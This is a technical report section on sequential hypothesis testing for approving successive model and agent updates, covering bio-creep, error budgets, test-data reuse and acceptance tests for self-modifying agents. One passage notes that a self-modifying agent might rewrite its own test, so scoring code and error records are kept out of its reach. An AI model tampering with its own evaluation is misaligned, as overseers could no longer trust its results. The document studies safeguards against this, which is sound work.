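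The main example in the e-detector paper tracks the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis is that the team was losing by at least one point on average. The paper assumes only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and it sets the cutoff at 1,000, which is more than ten seasons of games. The e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. This is a single series with a change that everyone already knew about, so it shows that the method works on messy data but not how quickly it would find a rare failure in a language model.

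As with a single bet, the guarantee requires every bet to be fair or unfavourable while the model is safe, so it needs a definition of "safe", such as the 1% limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends this to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. That would suit a developer who has no agreed limit and only wants to know whether the model's behaviour has changed.

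## Approving successive software updates under one error budget

A developer who ships updates must decide about each version separately, and every version she approves can become the standard for the next. Statisticians have studied this problem for medical software. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay fixed after approval. It was considering approving a manufacturer's update protocol once, after which the manufacturer could deploy changes without further review, but the proposal didn't include a specific design for the protocol. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treated the protocol as a series of hypothesis tests and simulated several versions of it. The simulations are evidence about approval rules for diagnostic software, not about how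 frontier models fail.

### Bio-creep

Drug regulators first met this problem in noninferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than the current one by no more than a set margin. If the new drug passes, it may become the comparator in the next trial, which allows another margin of loss. A chain of successful trials can therefore end with a drug much worse than the first, a decline that statisticians call bio-creep. This can happen without any statistical errors. With a margin of 5 percentage points, five successive updates that each lose 4 points should all pass, and together they lose 20 points.

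Feng and colleagues expect the risk to be greater for software, because manufacturers can change it quickly and can design each update after seeing how earlier ones fared. Their criterion is stricter than plain noninferiority. An update to a diagnostic model is acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) nor its specificity (the share of healthy people it doesn't flag) falls by more than 5 points, and at least one of them improves. But suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

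The choice of comparator therefore matters as much as the error rate. The Reset policy compares each update with the latest approved version, and the Baseline policy compares it with the original, both at the 5% level. A third policy, BAC (for "bad approval count"), requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window.

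BAC's extra comparisons use little of the error budget. The policy makes them in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first one the update fails. A bad update is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. If each comparison has error rate $\alpha_t$, the probability of approving a bad update is therefore at most $\alpha_t$, however many versions are on the list. The levels $\alpha_t$ of all updates in the window must sum to at most the budget, and each level becomes available again when its update leaves the window.

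The researchers ran each scenario 50 times. In the first, a manufacturer proposed alternating updates like the pair above for 200 rounds. In the second, which lasted 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds.

| Policy | Slow decline: final specificity / sensitivity | Slow decline: bad approvals in the worst window | Rise and fall: final specificity / sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals in the worst window |
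|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% / 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% | 0 |
| Baseline | 77.8% / 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% / 74.9% | 6.3 |
| Reset | 71.9% / 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% / 80.1% | 0.02 |
| BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% / 79.9% | 0 |

Under Reset, the slow decline ended with software that missed about 28 of every 100 sick people instead of 21. Baseline resisted the slow decline but did badly in the second scenario, because an update could lose everything gained since the original and still pass. BAC finished within about a point of the best policy in both scenarios.

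BAC delays good updates. In a scenario where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, specificity averaged 75.3% over the 20 rounds under BAC, 77.0% under Reset and 79.0% when every update was approved. The budget was also loose by the standards of this report's examples, allowing an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 rounds, or two or three over 200 rounds. With an unlimited window, the policy would never regain any budget it used. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

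All of this assumes that a better model stays better. In an experiment where the ranking of models changed over time, BAC ended with about 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for never updating. Proposals looked good when the policy tested them but turned out worse later. The researchers advise checking that rankings are fairly stable before using the policy.

The fixed 1% limit in the earlier clearance tests gives some protection against bio-creep. Like Baseline, it lets a later model give up improvements that earlier models made, but only up to the limit. Comparing a new model with earlier ones already judged safe, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, is more vulnerable to bio-creep. If the reference is always the latest model, each comparison can be correct while the models become steadily more dangerous.

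### Which error rate suits safety

A fixed limit does nothing about chance errors, which still accumulate with every new version. Let $R$ be the number of null hypotheses that the developer rejects over the whole stream and $V$ the number that she rejects falsely. In symbols, the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

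In a stream of clearance tests, the familywise error rate is the probability of ever clearing an unsafe model, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of cleared models that are unsafe. In a stream of alarm tests, the first is the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the second is the expected share of alarms that are false.

The false discovery rate is never higher than the familywise error rate, so a developer who controls only the false discovery rate can use looser cutoffs. Accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for looser cutoffs is hard to justify for clearances.

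A false discovery rate of 5% over a hundred clearances allows five unsafe releases on average, and a single one may be disastrous. When there are few rejections, as for a developer who clears ten models a year, the actual share of false discoveries can also be well above its expected value. Javanmard and Montanari (2017) note this problem in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* and develop separate bounds on the probability of a large share.

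A share of false alarms is easier to tolerate, because a false alarm usually leads to more testing and some delay. People will still take alarms seriously if one in twenty is false.

Controlling the false discovery rate gives the developer no extra leeway on alarms until she has raised some genuine ones. If every model in the stream is safe, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of raising any false alarm. But most models that reach a release test are probably safe, so correct clearances accumulate and the false discovery rate allows increasingly lenient clearance tests. This laxer criterion therefore gives the most leeway on clearances, where it is least welcome.

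### Dividing 5% among the evaluations

The simplest way to control the familywise error rate at 5% is to give each evaluation its own error rate, with the rates adding up to at most 5%. This works even if the evaluations are correlated, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities.

If the developer knows there will be $N$ evaluations, Bonferroni's correction gives each one $0.05/N$. For twenty evaluations, the cutoff is 400 each time. But if there is a twenty-first model, she has no budget left to test it, and if the project ends after five evaluations, she leaves three quarters of the budget unused.

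Alpha-spending needs no such number. In Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, the developer may use any sequence of error rates whose total is at most the budget, even an infinite sequence. One choice uses the fact that $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. Evaluation $t$ then gets

$$\alpha_t = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

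and its cutoff is $1/\alpha_t \approx 32.9\,t^2$. The first cutoff is about 33 and the twentieth about 13,160. With a 1% limit and the largest bet from the hand-worked clearance test, the two schemes require the following numbers of clean trials.

| Evaluation | Cutoff with alpha-spending | Clean trials with alpha-spending | Clean trials with an equal split over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 348 | 597 |
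| 2 | 132 | 486 | 597 |
| 5 | 822 | 668 | 597 |
| 10 | 3,290 | 806 | 597 |
| 20 | 13,160 | 944 | 597 |
| 21 | 14,508 | 954 | No budget left |

The cutoff rises 400-fold between the first evaluation and the twentieth, but the number of clean trials needed less than triples because it depends on the logarithm of the cutoff. Over all twenty evaluations, alpha-spending requires about 15,400 clean trials, compared with 11,940 for the equal split. The extra trials seem worthwhile because alpha-spending can be used without knowing the number of evaluations in advance.

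Longer tests also make good models less likely to pass. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 71% chance of completing 348 trials without a failure, but only a 39% chance of completing 944. In an alarm test, the stricter cutoffs in later evaluations instead let a dangerous model run for longer. With the earlier bet, in which each failure multiplies wealth by 10.9, two consecutive failures at the start of the first evaluation raise the alarm, but the twentieth evaluation requires four.

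The developer must fix the weights before she sees the results, and $t$ must count every model she tests, including those she later abandons. If she counted only the models that passed, she could keep testing new models at the same level until one passed.

### Reusing the same test data

So far each evaluation has used fresh prompts. But good test cases are often scarce, so a developer may want to run every update on the same set. She then risks learning about the set from the results and, perhaps without meaning to, building updates that suit those particular cases.

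Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately overfits to a reused test set. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases and pushed further in any direction that won approval. With each test at the 10% level and no correction, the chance of approving at least one inferior update was 75%. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had improved by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

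Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. Her next update can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of passes and failures. Before the second test there are two possible histories, before the third there are four, and so on, so $T$ tests involve at most $2^T - 1$ possible updates. If the chance of a false approval is small enough for each of these, the bound holds whichever of them she submits.

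The same calculation works for clearance tests that allow no failures. Fifteen tests involve 32,767 possible models, so a 5% budget leaves each one an error rate of about 0.00015%. To pass, a model must answer 1,333 prompts without a failure. Fifteen separate sets, with the budget split equally, would need 568 prompts each, or 8,520 in total. Reusing one set saves prompts but increases grading, since fifteen models would produce 19,995 answers. The saving also depends on keeping the prompts and individual scores secret from the people who train the models, who could otherwise use them to produce models outside the 32,767 counted.

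Splitting the error budget equally over every possible history is wasteful, because the developer follows only one. To avoid this waste, Feng and colleagues' 2022 method passes an approved update's share of the budget to later tests. This is safe when each test uses fresh data. If the approval was correct, the null hypothesis was false, so the test could not have produced a false approval and its share of the budget was never at risk. If the approval was wrong, the familywise error has already happened, and later errors do not make it more likely.

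Two refinements take account of the similarity between updates. The first uses the correlation between the updates the developer has tested. The second requires the developer to write down in advance an exact procedure for generating updates, and the test becomes more powerful the closer the real updates stay to the planned ones.

In a second simulation, the developer kept retraining a model on new data and submitted up to 15 updates to a test set of 800 cases. On average, the developer won approval for two updates with the equal split, 4.5 with recycling alone, and 5 and 5.5 with the two refinements. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the equal split. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller gaps between them, when the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure from real intensive-care records. That test set contained 500 admissions.

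### Earning budget with each rejection

Recycling never raises the total budget above its starting value. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, does. It keeps a running budget of permitted error, which Javanmard and Montanari call a potential. This budget differs from the bettor's wealth, which measures evidence. If $W_{j-1}$ is the budget before test $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the error rate the developer chooses for that test, then

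$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if she does not reject,} \\[2mm] W_{j-1} + b_0 & \text{if she rejects.} \end{cases}$$

She may choose any $\alpha_j$ for which the possible loss is no more than her present budget.

Suppose she starts with a budget of 0.05, gains $b_0 = 0.05$ for each rejection, and risks half of her current budget on each test. In the first clearance test she risks 0.025, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.4% and a cutoff of 41. If the model is not cleared, her budget falls to 0.025 and the next cutoff is 81. If the second model is cleared, her budget rises to 0.075 and the third model faces a cutoff of 28.

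With these settings, the expected number of false rejections is at most $0.05\,(\mathbb{E}[R] + 1)$. The proof requires that a true null hypothesis has at most an $\alpha_j$ chance of rejection given all earlier decisions. This guarantee compares two averages, so it differs slightly from control of the false discovery rate. Javanmard and Montanari prove control of the false discovery rate for a class of related rules when the tests are independent and an extra rejection never makes a later test stricter. They also give a more cautious version for dependent tests. The discussion of self-modifying agents below covers e-LOND, a rule for e-values.

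Ramdas and colleagues explain the rewards with a simple estimate. The expected number of false rejections so far is at most the sum of the error rates used, so the share of false rejections is roughly at most

$$\frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_t}{\max(R_t, 1)},$$

where $R_t$ is the number of rejections so far. Each further rejection adds 1 to the denominator, so the developer can spend another 0.05 in the numerator and keep the ratio at 5%.

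In a stream of clearance tests, past approvals therefore make later ones easier to get. After ten straight clearances, the budget in the example is 0.55 and the next cutoff is 4.6. The eleventh model needs only 153 clean trials, and a model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts has a 21% chance of clearance. Clearing the first ten models does not make the eleventh safer, especially if it is the first with a new capability. A developer could even build up budget by submitting small, harmless models and then use it to clear a risky one.

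Feng and colleagues anticipated a version of this trick in their 2019 paper, in which a manufacturer alternates between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other and wins approval every time. In their policy with rewards, the budget grows only when an approved model proves strictly better than the last "benchmark", the previous model to have passed that stricter test. This prevents the manufacturer from gaining budget by alternating, but a long run of real improvements still makes the next approval easier.

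### Running out of budget and careless late rejections

Ramdas and colleagues describe two faults of alpha-investing. One is "alpha-death", the loss of nearly all the budget during a long stretch without rejections. A developer hopes for such a stretch in an alarm stream, since it means her models look safe. But if she risks half her budget each time, ten safe models in a row raise the cutoff for the eleventh to about 41,000, compared with about 4,000 under alpha-spending. She could risk a smaller share each time, but her first tests would then be less sensitive.

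"Piggybacking" is the opposite fault, in which a run of early rejections builds up so much error budget that later tests reject null hypotheses too easily. The false discovery rate over the whole stream may stay below 5% while false rejections cluster in a recent stretch. The researchers simulated 1,000 tests in which most null hypotheses were false, followed by 1,000 in which most were true. The share of rejections that were false spiked soon after the change.

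They fix this by giving old decisions less weight. Each rejection, true or false, counts in full when it happens, and every later test multiplies its weight by $\delta$. The decaying-memory false discovery rate is the expected ratio of weighted false rejections to all weighted rejections. The budget earned from past rejections shrinks at the same rate. With $\delta = 0.99$, this greatly reduced the spike in the simulation but lost some power in the second half.

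A testing procedure can run out of error budget and stop making discoveries, a problem called alpha-death. To recover, the procedure can abstain from testing until the weighted number of rejections is close to zero, then restart with a full budget. In a simulation in which only 1% of null hypotheses were false, the ordinary procedure ran out of budget and made no more discoveries, while the abstaining one recovered.

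These settings suit an internet company that runs thousands of experiments. For a developer who runs 26 evaluations a year, a rejection would take more than two and a half years to lose half its weight at $\delta = 0.99$. After a single rejection, she would have to abstain for 230 evaluations, nearly nine years, before the weight fell below 0.1, the threshold for a restart in the simulation. She could choose a smaller $\delta$, but abstaining from alarm tests would still mean a period without monitoring. In a clearance stream, abstaining is safe, but the developer can release nothing in the meantime.

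Ramdas and colleagues also mention restarting on a fixed schedule, such as every calendar year. This is simpler, but the guarantee covers each year separately. With a 5% familywise bound per year, the chance of at least one false clearance over ten independent years could reach 40%.

For clearances, decaying memory makes old approvals help a developer less over time, but recent approvals still make the next one easier, so familywise control with recycling seems the better choice. For alarms, when real danger is rare, a guarantee on an e-detector's average run length is probably more useful than control of either error rate.

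### A lifetime guarantee in robotics

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) combines alpha-spending, recycling and anytime-valid tests over an open-ended series of updates to a robot's controller, the program that chooses its actions. The robot already has a controller known to be safe, and new ones come from a simulator that may be inaccurate. The paper's method, Dejavu, decides whether to deploy each new controller before it has acted in the real environment.

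It does so with data from the controller already in use. Each recorded run has a cost, such as the time spent above a speed limit. Dejavu reweights the cost of each step by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to take the actions up to that point. The average of these reweighted costs over many runs gives the new controller's expected cost. Dejavu then bets against the hypothesis that this cost exceeds the allowed level, using the same kind of multiplier as the hand-worked clearance test. It deploys the controller once the evidence is strong enough. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

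Dejavu releases the error budget in the same shrinking shares as the restarted bets in the previous section: $\tfrac12, \tfrac16, \tfrac1{12}$ and so on. When a controller passes, the error rate allotted to its test carries over to the next test, and the robot starts collecting new data. When a controller fails, the next candidate can be tested on the data already collected, at error rates fixed before any of that data came in. This reuse is valid only if nobody trains or chooses the next candidate using that data or the earlier test results. The 2022 method for medical software lets the developer react to each pass or failure, but to do so it must cover every possible history.

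Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most the error budget plus the probability that the first controller was unsafe. In their experiments, the budget was 7.5% and the probability for the first controller was 2.5%, so the lifetime bound was 10%.

The rule for dividing the budget works with any anytime-valid test, so a developer could use it for clearance tests on fresh prompts. With a 5% budget and the largest bet, the first model would need 437 clean trials, compared with 348 under plain alpha-spending. If every model is cleared, the twentieth would need 350, compared with 944 under plain alpha-spending. Past clearances make later ones easier here too, but the error rate for a single test and the chance of any false clearance both stay within the original 5%. If the first model is refused, the second needs 505 clean trials.

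Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and a small grid of ice. The "real" environment was a simulation, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. An older method that runs a statistical test before each deployment was also safe but barely improved on its starting controller. A method that trained directly in the real environment earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

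Twenty runs are too few to check a 10% bound closely, since even no violations in twenty would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 14%. The proof supports the bound more strongly, but it assumes independent runs, an environment that does not change, and a known ceiling on the weights. The last assumption would be hard to meet for a language model. A long answer involves hundreds of word choices, and its weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for each choice, so a few answers could dominate the estimate.

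## Acceptance tests for agents that modify themselves

Some AI agents now write their own updates. The agent, or another model that works with it, proposes a change to the agent's prompt, tools or code and scores the changed version on a small test set. It usually keeps the change if the score goes up. The next proposal starts from the version it kept, so a wrong decision carries over into later versions.

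Two preprints require a proposed change to pass a sequential test before it is adopted. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each change separately, and *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) also limits the errors over the whole series. Both test whether a change improves performance, so applying them to safety is an inference. The same tests would work with safe answers in place of correct ones, and they would then be clearance tests of the null hypothesis that the new version is no safer than the current one. A false acceptance here is the acceptance of a change that brings no improvement, which ZayxShawn calls a false commit and Guo calls a false adoption.

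### A separate bet on each change

PACE gives the current version and the candidate the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. For each remaining problem, let $w$ be 1 if only the candidate is right and 0 if only the current version is. The bettor's wealth $E$ starts at 1, and each of these problems changes it to

$$E\,(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)).$$

If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the bet is never favourable. PACE accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches the usual cutoff of $1/\alpha$, so it accepts a candidate that is no better with probability at most $\alpha$. ZayxShawn uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha$ = 5%, the same half-wealth stake and cutoff of 20 as in the 20-prompt example, so eight straight wins are enough for acceptance.

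The experiments used small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. Every decision to accept or reject an edit was based on the same 40 development problems. A separate set of 120 audit problems, not used in these decisions, showed whether each accepted edit had helped.

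In the controlled runs, the prompt started with a harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, known improvement among many useless edits. ZayxShawn ran this five times with each of the two larger models. The usual keep-if-better rule accepted about three edits per run, and 42% of them were false acceptances with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each run. It also evaluated about 18% fewer development problems, because it stops as soon as the evidence is decisive. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by about 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation, while the usual rule averaged 54 and varied widely.

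Ten correct acceptances are too few to establish a low error rate, since they are compatible with up to about 26% of acceptances being false. A conventional paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in these runs. ZayxShawn prefers betting because it doesn't require choosing the sample size in advance, which is hard when the size of the improvement is unknown.

Other runs had no planted improvement, and random sampling made the agent's answers vary. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which the audit labelled 72–100% false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted no edits with the largest model and, over three runs, one edit with each of the two smaller models. The reported false shares imply that both were false acceptances, so PACE did not avoid them in every run.

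ZayxShawn states explicitly that the 5% bound applies to each decision, not to the whole run. The experiments cover only prompt edits, with one model family and one proposer, inside the author's own loop. PACE also can't detect effects that the development problems don't measure.

It often misses small improvements too. On 40 problems, a candidate must at some point be at least eight problems ahead, so an edit that fixes 10% of problems and breaks none would pass only about 4% of the time. The same requirement makes tests for rare safety failures long. If the current version fails on 1% of prompts and the candidate never fails, eight wins take 800 prompts on average. If the candidate still fails on 0.5%, and the two versions fail independently, the average is at least about 5,000.

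### Freezing the candidate

Guo's procedure fixes the candidate before anyone opens the test data. If the developer changes the candidate's prompt, settings or weights in response to the results, the changed version is a new candidate and needs a new test on new data.

Guo showed why by simulating 64 variants of a candidate, none good enough to accept. When the developer chose one variant using separate data and then tested it, the evidence for it reached a cutoff of 20 in 0.05% of 100,000 trials. The rate was 3.8% when the developer tested all 64, chose the one with the strongest evidence and counted that same evidence. It fell to 0.06% when the developer chose the variant in the same way but tested it again on fresh data.

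The increase matches what 64 independent chances should produce, since $1 - (1-0.0006)^{64} \approx 3.8\%$. The result stays under 5% only because this test's error rate is so low. If the error rate were the full 5%, at least one of the 64 would pass 96% of the time. A developer makes the same mistake by running the release evaluation on several checkpoints and submitting the one with the best result.

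Guo also requires a candidate to improve by more than a set margin in each of several environments, or test conditions, that the developer names beforehand. The developer computes one e-value per environment and uses the lowest, which is valid for the same reason as the lowest wealth from several parallel games. The environments don't have to be independent.

This requirement mattered in a simulated 20-step search that Guo repeated 5,000 times. Some changes improved results in both environments, while others improved them in the development environment but worsened them in the audit environment. When the developer tested only the development environment, an average of 62% of acceptances failed the two-environment standard, even though she corrected properly for the number of tests. Using the lowest e-value produced no false acceptances but reduced the share of good candidates accepted from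 46% to between 19% and 25%, depending on how she divided the data between environments.

One of the environments could be a safety evaluation. Guo's margins are zero or positive, so the rule as written would accept only changes that make the agent safer. A developer who only wants to ensure that a capability upgrade doesn't reduce safety would need a negative margin for that evaluation, which allows a small loss. A series of such losses could add up to bio-creep.

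A developer can test a candidate in several environments with fewer observations by testing in one environment at a time and moving to the next only if the candidate passes. When Guo replayed 600 comparisons between small neural networks, this procedure accepted the same candidates as full testing in two environments, using an average of 702 observations per candidate instead of 1,600.

An agent that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its test. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the scoring code, access to the test data and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach. Failed tests use up budget, as in alpha-spending, and so do interrupted ones. A restart must not reset the count. Wu, Yin and colleagues prove a familywise bound over an unlimited series of changes, assuming the protected part works as declared. *Self-Evolving Agents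 with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the same kind of shrinking budget and tries to correct for the way an accepted edit changes the conditions of later tests.

### Limiting errors over the whole series

Guo combines the candidates' e-values with e-LOND, a rule for controlling the false discovery rate from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023). The developer first chooses weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that add up to at most 1. If she has accepted $R_{t-1}$ candidates so far, the error rate for candidate $t$ is

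$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1),$$

and she accepts the candidate if its e-value $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha_t$.

The proof is short. Suppose candidate $t$ is a false acceptance. Then $\alpha_t E_t \ge 1$, and the final number of acceptances $R$ is at least $R_{t-1}+1$. The candidate's contribution to the false share is $1/R$, which is at most

$$\frac{\alpha_t E_t}{R_{t-1}+1} = \alpha\,\gamma_t E_t.$$

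For a useless candidate, $E_t$ has an expected value of at most 1, so its expected contribution is at most $\alpha\gamma_t$. These bounds sum to at most $\alpha$ over all candidates. The number of earlier acceptances cancels out, so the tests may depend on one another in any way as long as each e-value is valid.

With the weights from the alpha-spending example, the twentieth candidate has a cutoff of 13,160 if the developer has accepted nothing, and 2,632 if she has accepted four earlier candidates. Past acceptances make later ones easier, which has the same drawback for safety decisions as in alpha-investing. Guo's familywise version leaves out the factor $R_{t-1}+1$, so the cutoff remains 13,160 regardless of past acceptances.

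To measure how many real improvements are missed because of this strictness, Guo gave the same e-values to four rules in series of 500 candidates, 5% of which were real improvements. The familywise rule accepted 41.5% of the improvements and e-LOND accepted 61.9%. Two newer rules, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, accepted 89.0% and 88.8%. The average share of false acceptances stayed below 0.06% under all four rules.

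The newer rules come from *e-GAI* (2025), which argues that e-LOND loses power because it is too cautious. Under e-LOND, the developer fixes each test's share of the budget in advance, while e-LORD lets the share depend on earlier results. This flexibility requires each e-value to be valid given everything that happened before the test, which Guo's freezing rule helps to ensure. A developer who wants familywise control can't use the newer rules to gain power, because they control only the false discovery rate.

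### Whether a series of changes needs a correction

Guo also simulated a developer who repeats a valid test without correcting for the series. When every candidate was useless, the chance of at least one false acceptance reached 99.9% by the 500th candidate.

ZayxShawn nevertheless considered a correction across rounds unnecessary and too conservative. The author tested one with decaying memory. At $\alpha$ = 1%, it missed the planted improvement completely, while PACE gained about 57 points. With only 20 development problems, the correction gained 41 points, compared with about 57 for PACE.

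These results are compatible because they concern different guarantees. ZayxShawn guarantees at most a 5% chance of error for each useless candidate, while Guo wants to limit errors over the whole series. Guo's uncorrected test rarely errs on any one candidate. If the tests are independent, a 99.9% chance of at least one error over 500 candidates corresponds to only about a 1.4% chance for each.

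ZayxShawn's runs were also much shorter. In the controlled runs with the 1.5-billion model, the usual rule scored 2,080 development problems per run, enough for at most 52 candidates at 40 problems each. With so few problems per candidate, each test's actual error rate is well below the permitted 5%. If the two versions disagree on only ten problems, a useless candidate can pass only by winning the first eight, which has a probability of at most 1 in 256. At that rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 18% over 50 independent candidates and 86% over 500. Five runs of about 50 candidates each could easily produce no false acceptances.

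Whether a correction is too cautious depends on how much data the developer has. Under alpha-spending, the first candidate needs 9 straight wins and the 50th needs 28. The 500th needs 40, which is every problem in ZayxShawn's development set. With several hundred problems, a large improvement could still pass.

PACE also reuses the same 40 problems, so later edits may overfit to them, as updates did in the medical-software simulations. If that happens, PACE's bets may no longer be fair. ZayxShawn treats this as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't cover. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that such reuse undermines the statistical guarantee even for a single candidate.

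One experiment tested several rules for accepting changes to a program that classifies forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and every decision used the same test set. Another 50,000 examples showed whether the accepted changes had really helped. The table gives the results of 30 runs for each combination of rule and test-set size.

| Rule | False acceptances, 2,000 test examples | Final gain in points, 2,000 test examples | False acceptances, 10,000 test examples | Final gain in points, 10,000 test examples |
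|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring change | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over all possible tests | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The separate 5% test is similar to PACE but uses a fixed sample size. With the smaller test set, it made only four false acceptances out of about 190 acceptances, although each run could include 1,600 tests. Most candidates were presumably clearly worse than the current version, so they had far less than a 5% chance of passing. Guo's 99.9% therefore describes an unfavourable case, and the figure for a real search may be much lower. Bonferroni's correction worsened the results considerably with 2,000 examples, but most of that loss disappeared with 10,000.

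Like the medical-software procedure for reused test data, Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, reveals only the decisions and sets an error budget that covers every history of decisions that could have led to the current test. By round 200, after three acceptances, the permitted error rate for one comparison is about $10^{-17}$. A candidate can still meet this limit with fewer than 60 disagreements if it wins them all.

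Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran PACE for 30 rounds on six combinations of task and model, five times each. PACE made no false acceptances in five combinations. In the sixth, the share of acceptances that were false averaged 6.7%, which is consistent with a single error. Two familywise rules based on the method of Wu and colleagues accepted only three changes in all their runs.

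The familywise correction may be only part of the reason. One of the two rules uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that ignores how much the scores actually vary. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the average gain on $n$ examples must exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}.$$

With 200 examples, the largest number available in this comparison, an uncorrected 5% test would require a gain of 17 points. If the error rate for attempt $k$ is $0.05/(k(k+1))$, the required gain is 19 points at the first attempt and 30 at the twentieth. At the twentieth attempt's error rate, PACE's bet would accept a candidate that fixed 23 of the 200 problems and broke none, a gain of 11.5 points. A more efficient test would therefore recover much of the power while keeping the correction.

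Gao and colleagues propose TRUST, a rule adapted from e-LORD. It produced the largest average gain, 24.8 points, compared with 22.4 for PACE and 23.6 for the usual rule. On average, 2.8% of its accepted changes brought no improvement. But TRUST guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller losses.

For a few dozen prompt edits, separate tests like PACE's seem adequate, since accepting a useless edit does limited harm. If a single false acceptance could make an agent dangerous, the developer should use a familywise correction and a larger test set.

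### Robot policies and leaderboards

In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) built a similar acceptance test for robot training. A language model directs rounds of training and evaluation in simulation, and the test determines whether a new control policy replaces the current one. To measure the error rate, Yu simulated comparisons between equally good policies, checking the results every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. A conventional paired test, repeated at each check, wrongly promoted the new policy in 16.1% of comparisons, about three times its nominal 5%. A betting test did so in 0.3%, and a sequential ratio test that averages over possible effect sizes in 0.7%. When the new policy was 8 points better, the betting test promoted it in 61% of comparisons, after an average of 920 episodes, and the sequential ratio test promoted it in 86%, after an average of 700.

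The low error rates depend on pairing, as in PACE. Both policies must start from the same states, so that a hard batch of episodes affects them equally. When Yu simulated disturbances that affected only one policy, the tests that update after every episode, including the betting test, had false promotion rates of 12% to 50%.

In an earlier training campaign of 27 rounds, the loop's highest score was 63% over 100 episodes, but repeated evaluation of the same policy over 1,200 episodes gave 56.5%. Yu estimates that the best of 27 such scores overstates the selected policy's true success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average.

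Controlling false promotions did not lead to better choices in Yu's experiment with eight checkpoints from a training run. Taking the last checkpoint gave a 60% success rate on held-out tasks, while the betting test's choices averaged 53.9% and the strictest fixed rule's choices averaged 50%. The checkpoints ranked differently on the selection tasks than on the held-out tasks, so more episodes of the same kind barely helped. The experiment used only one run, which kept improving, and Yu expects the comparison to reverse for a run that gets worse towards the end.

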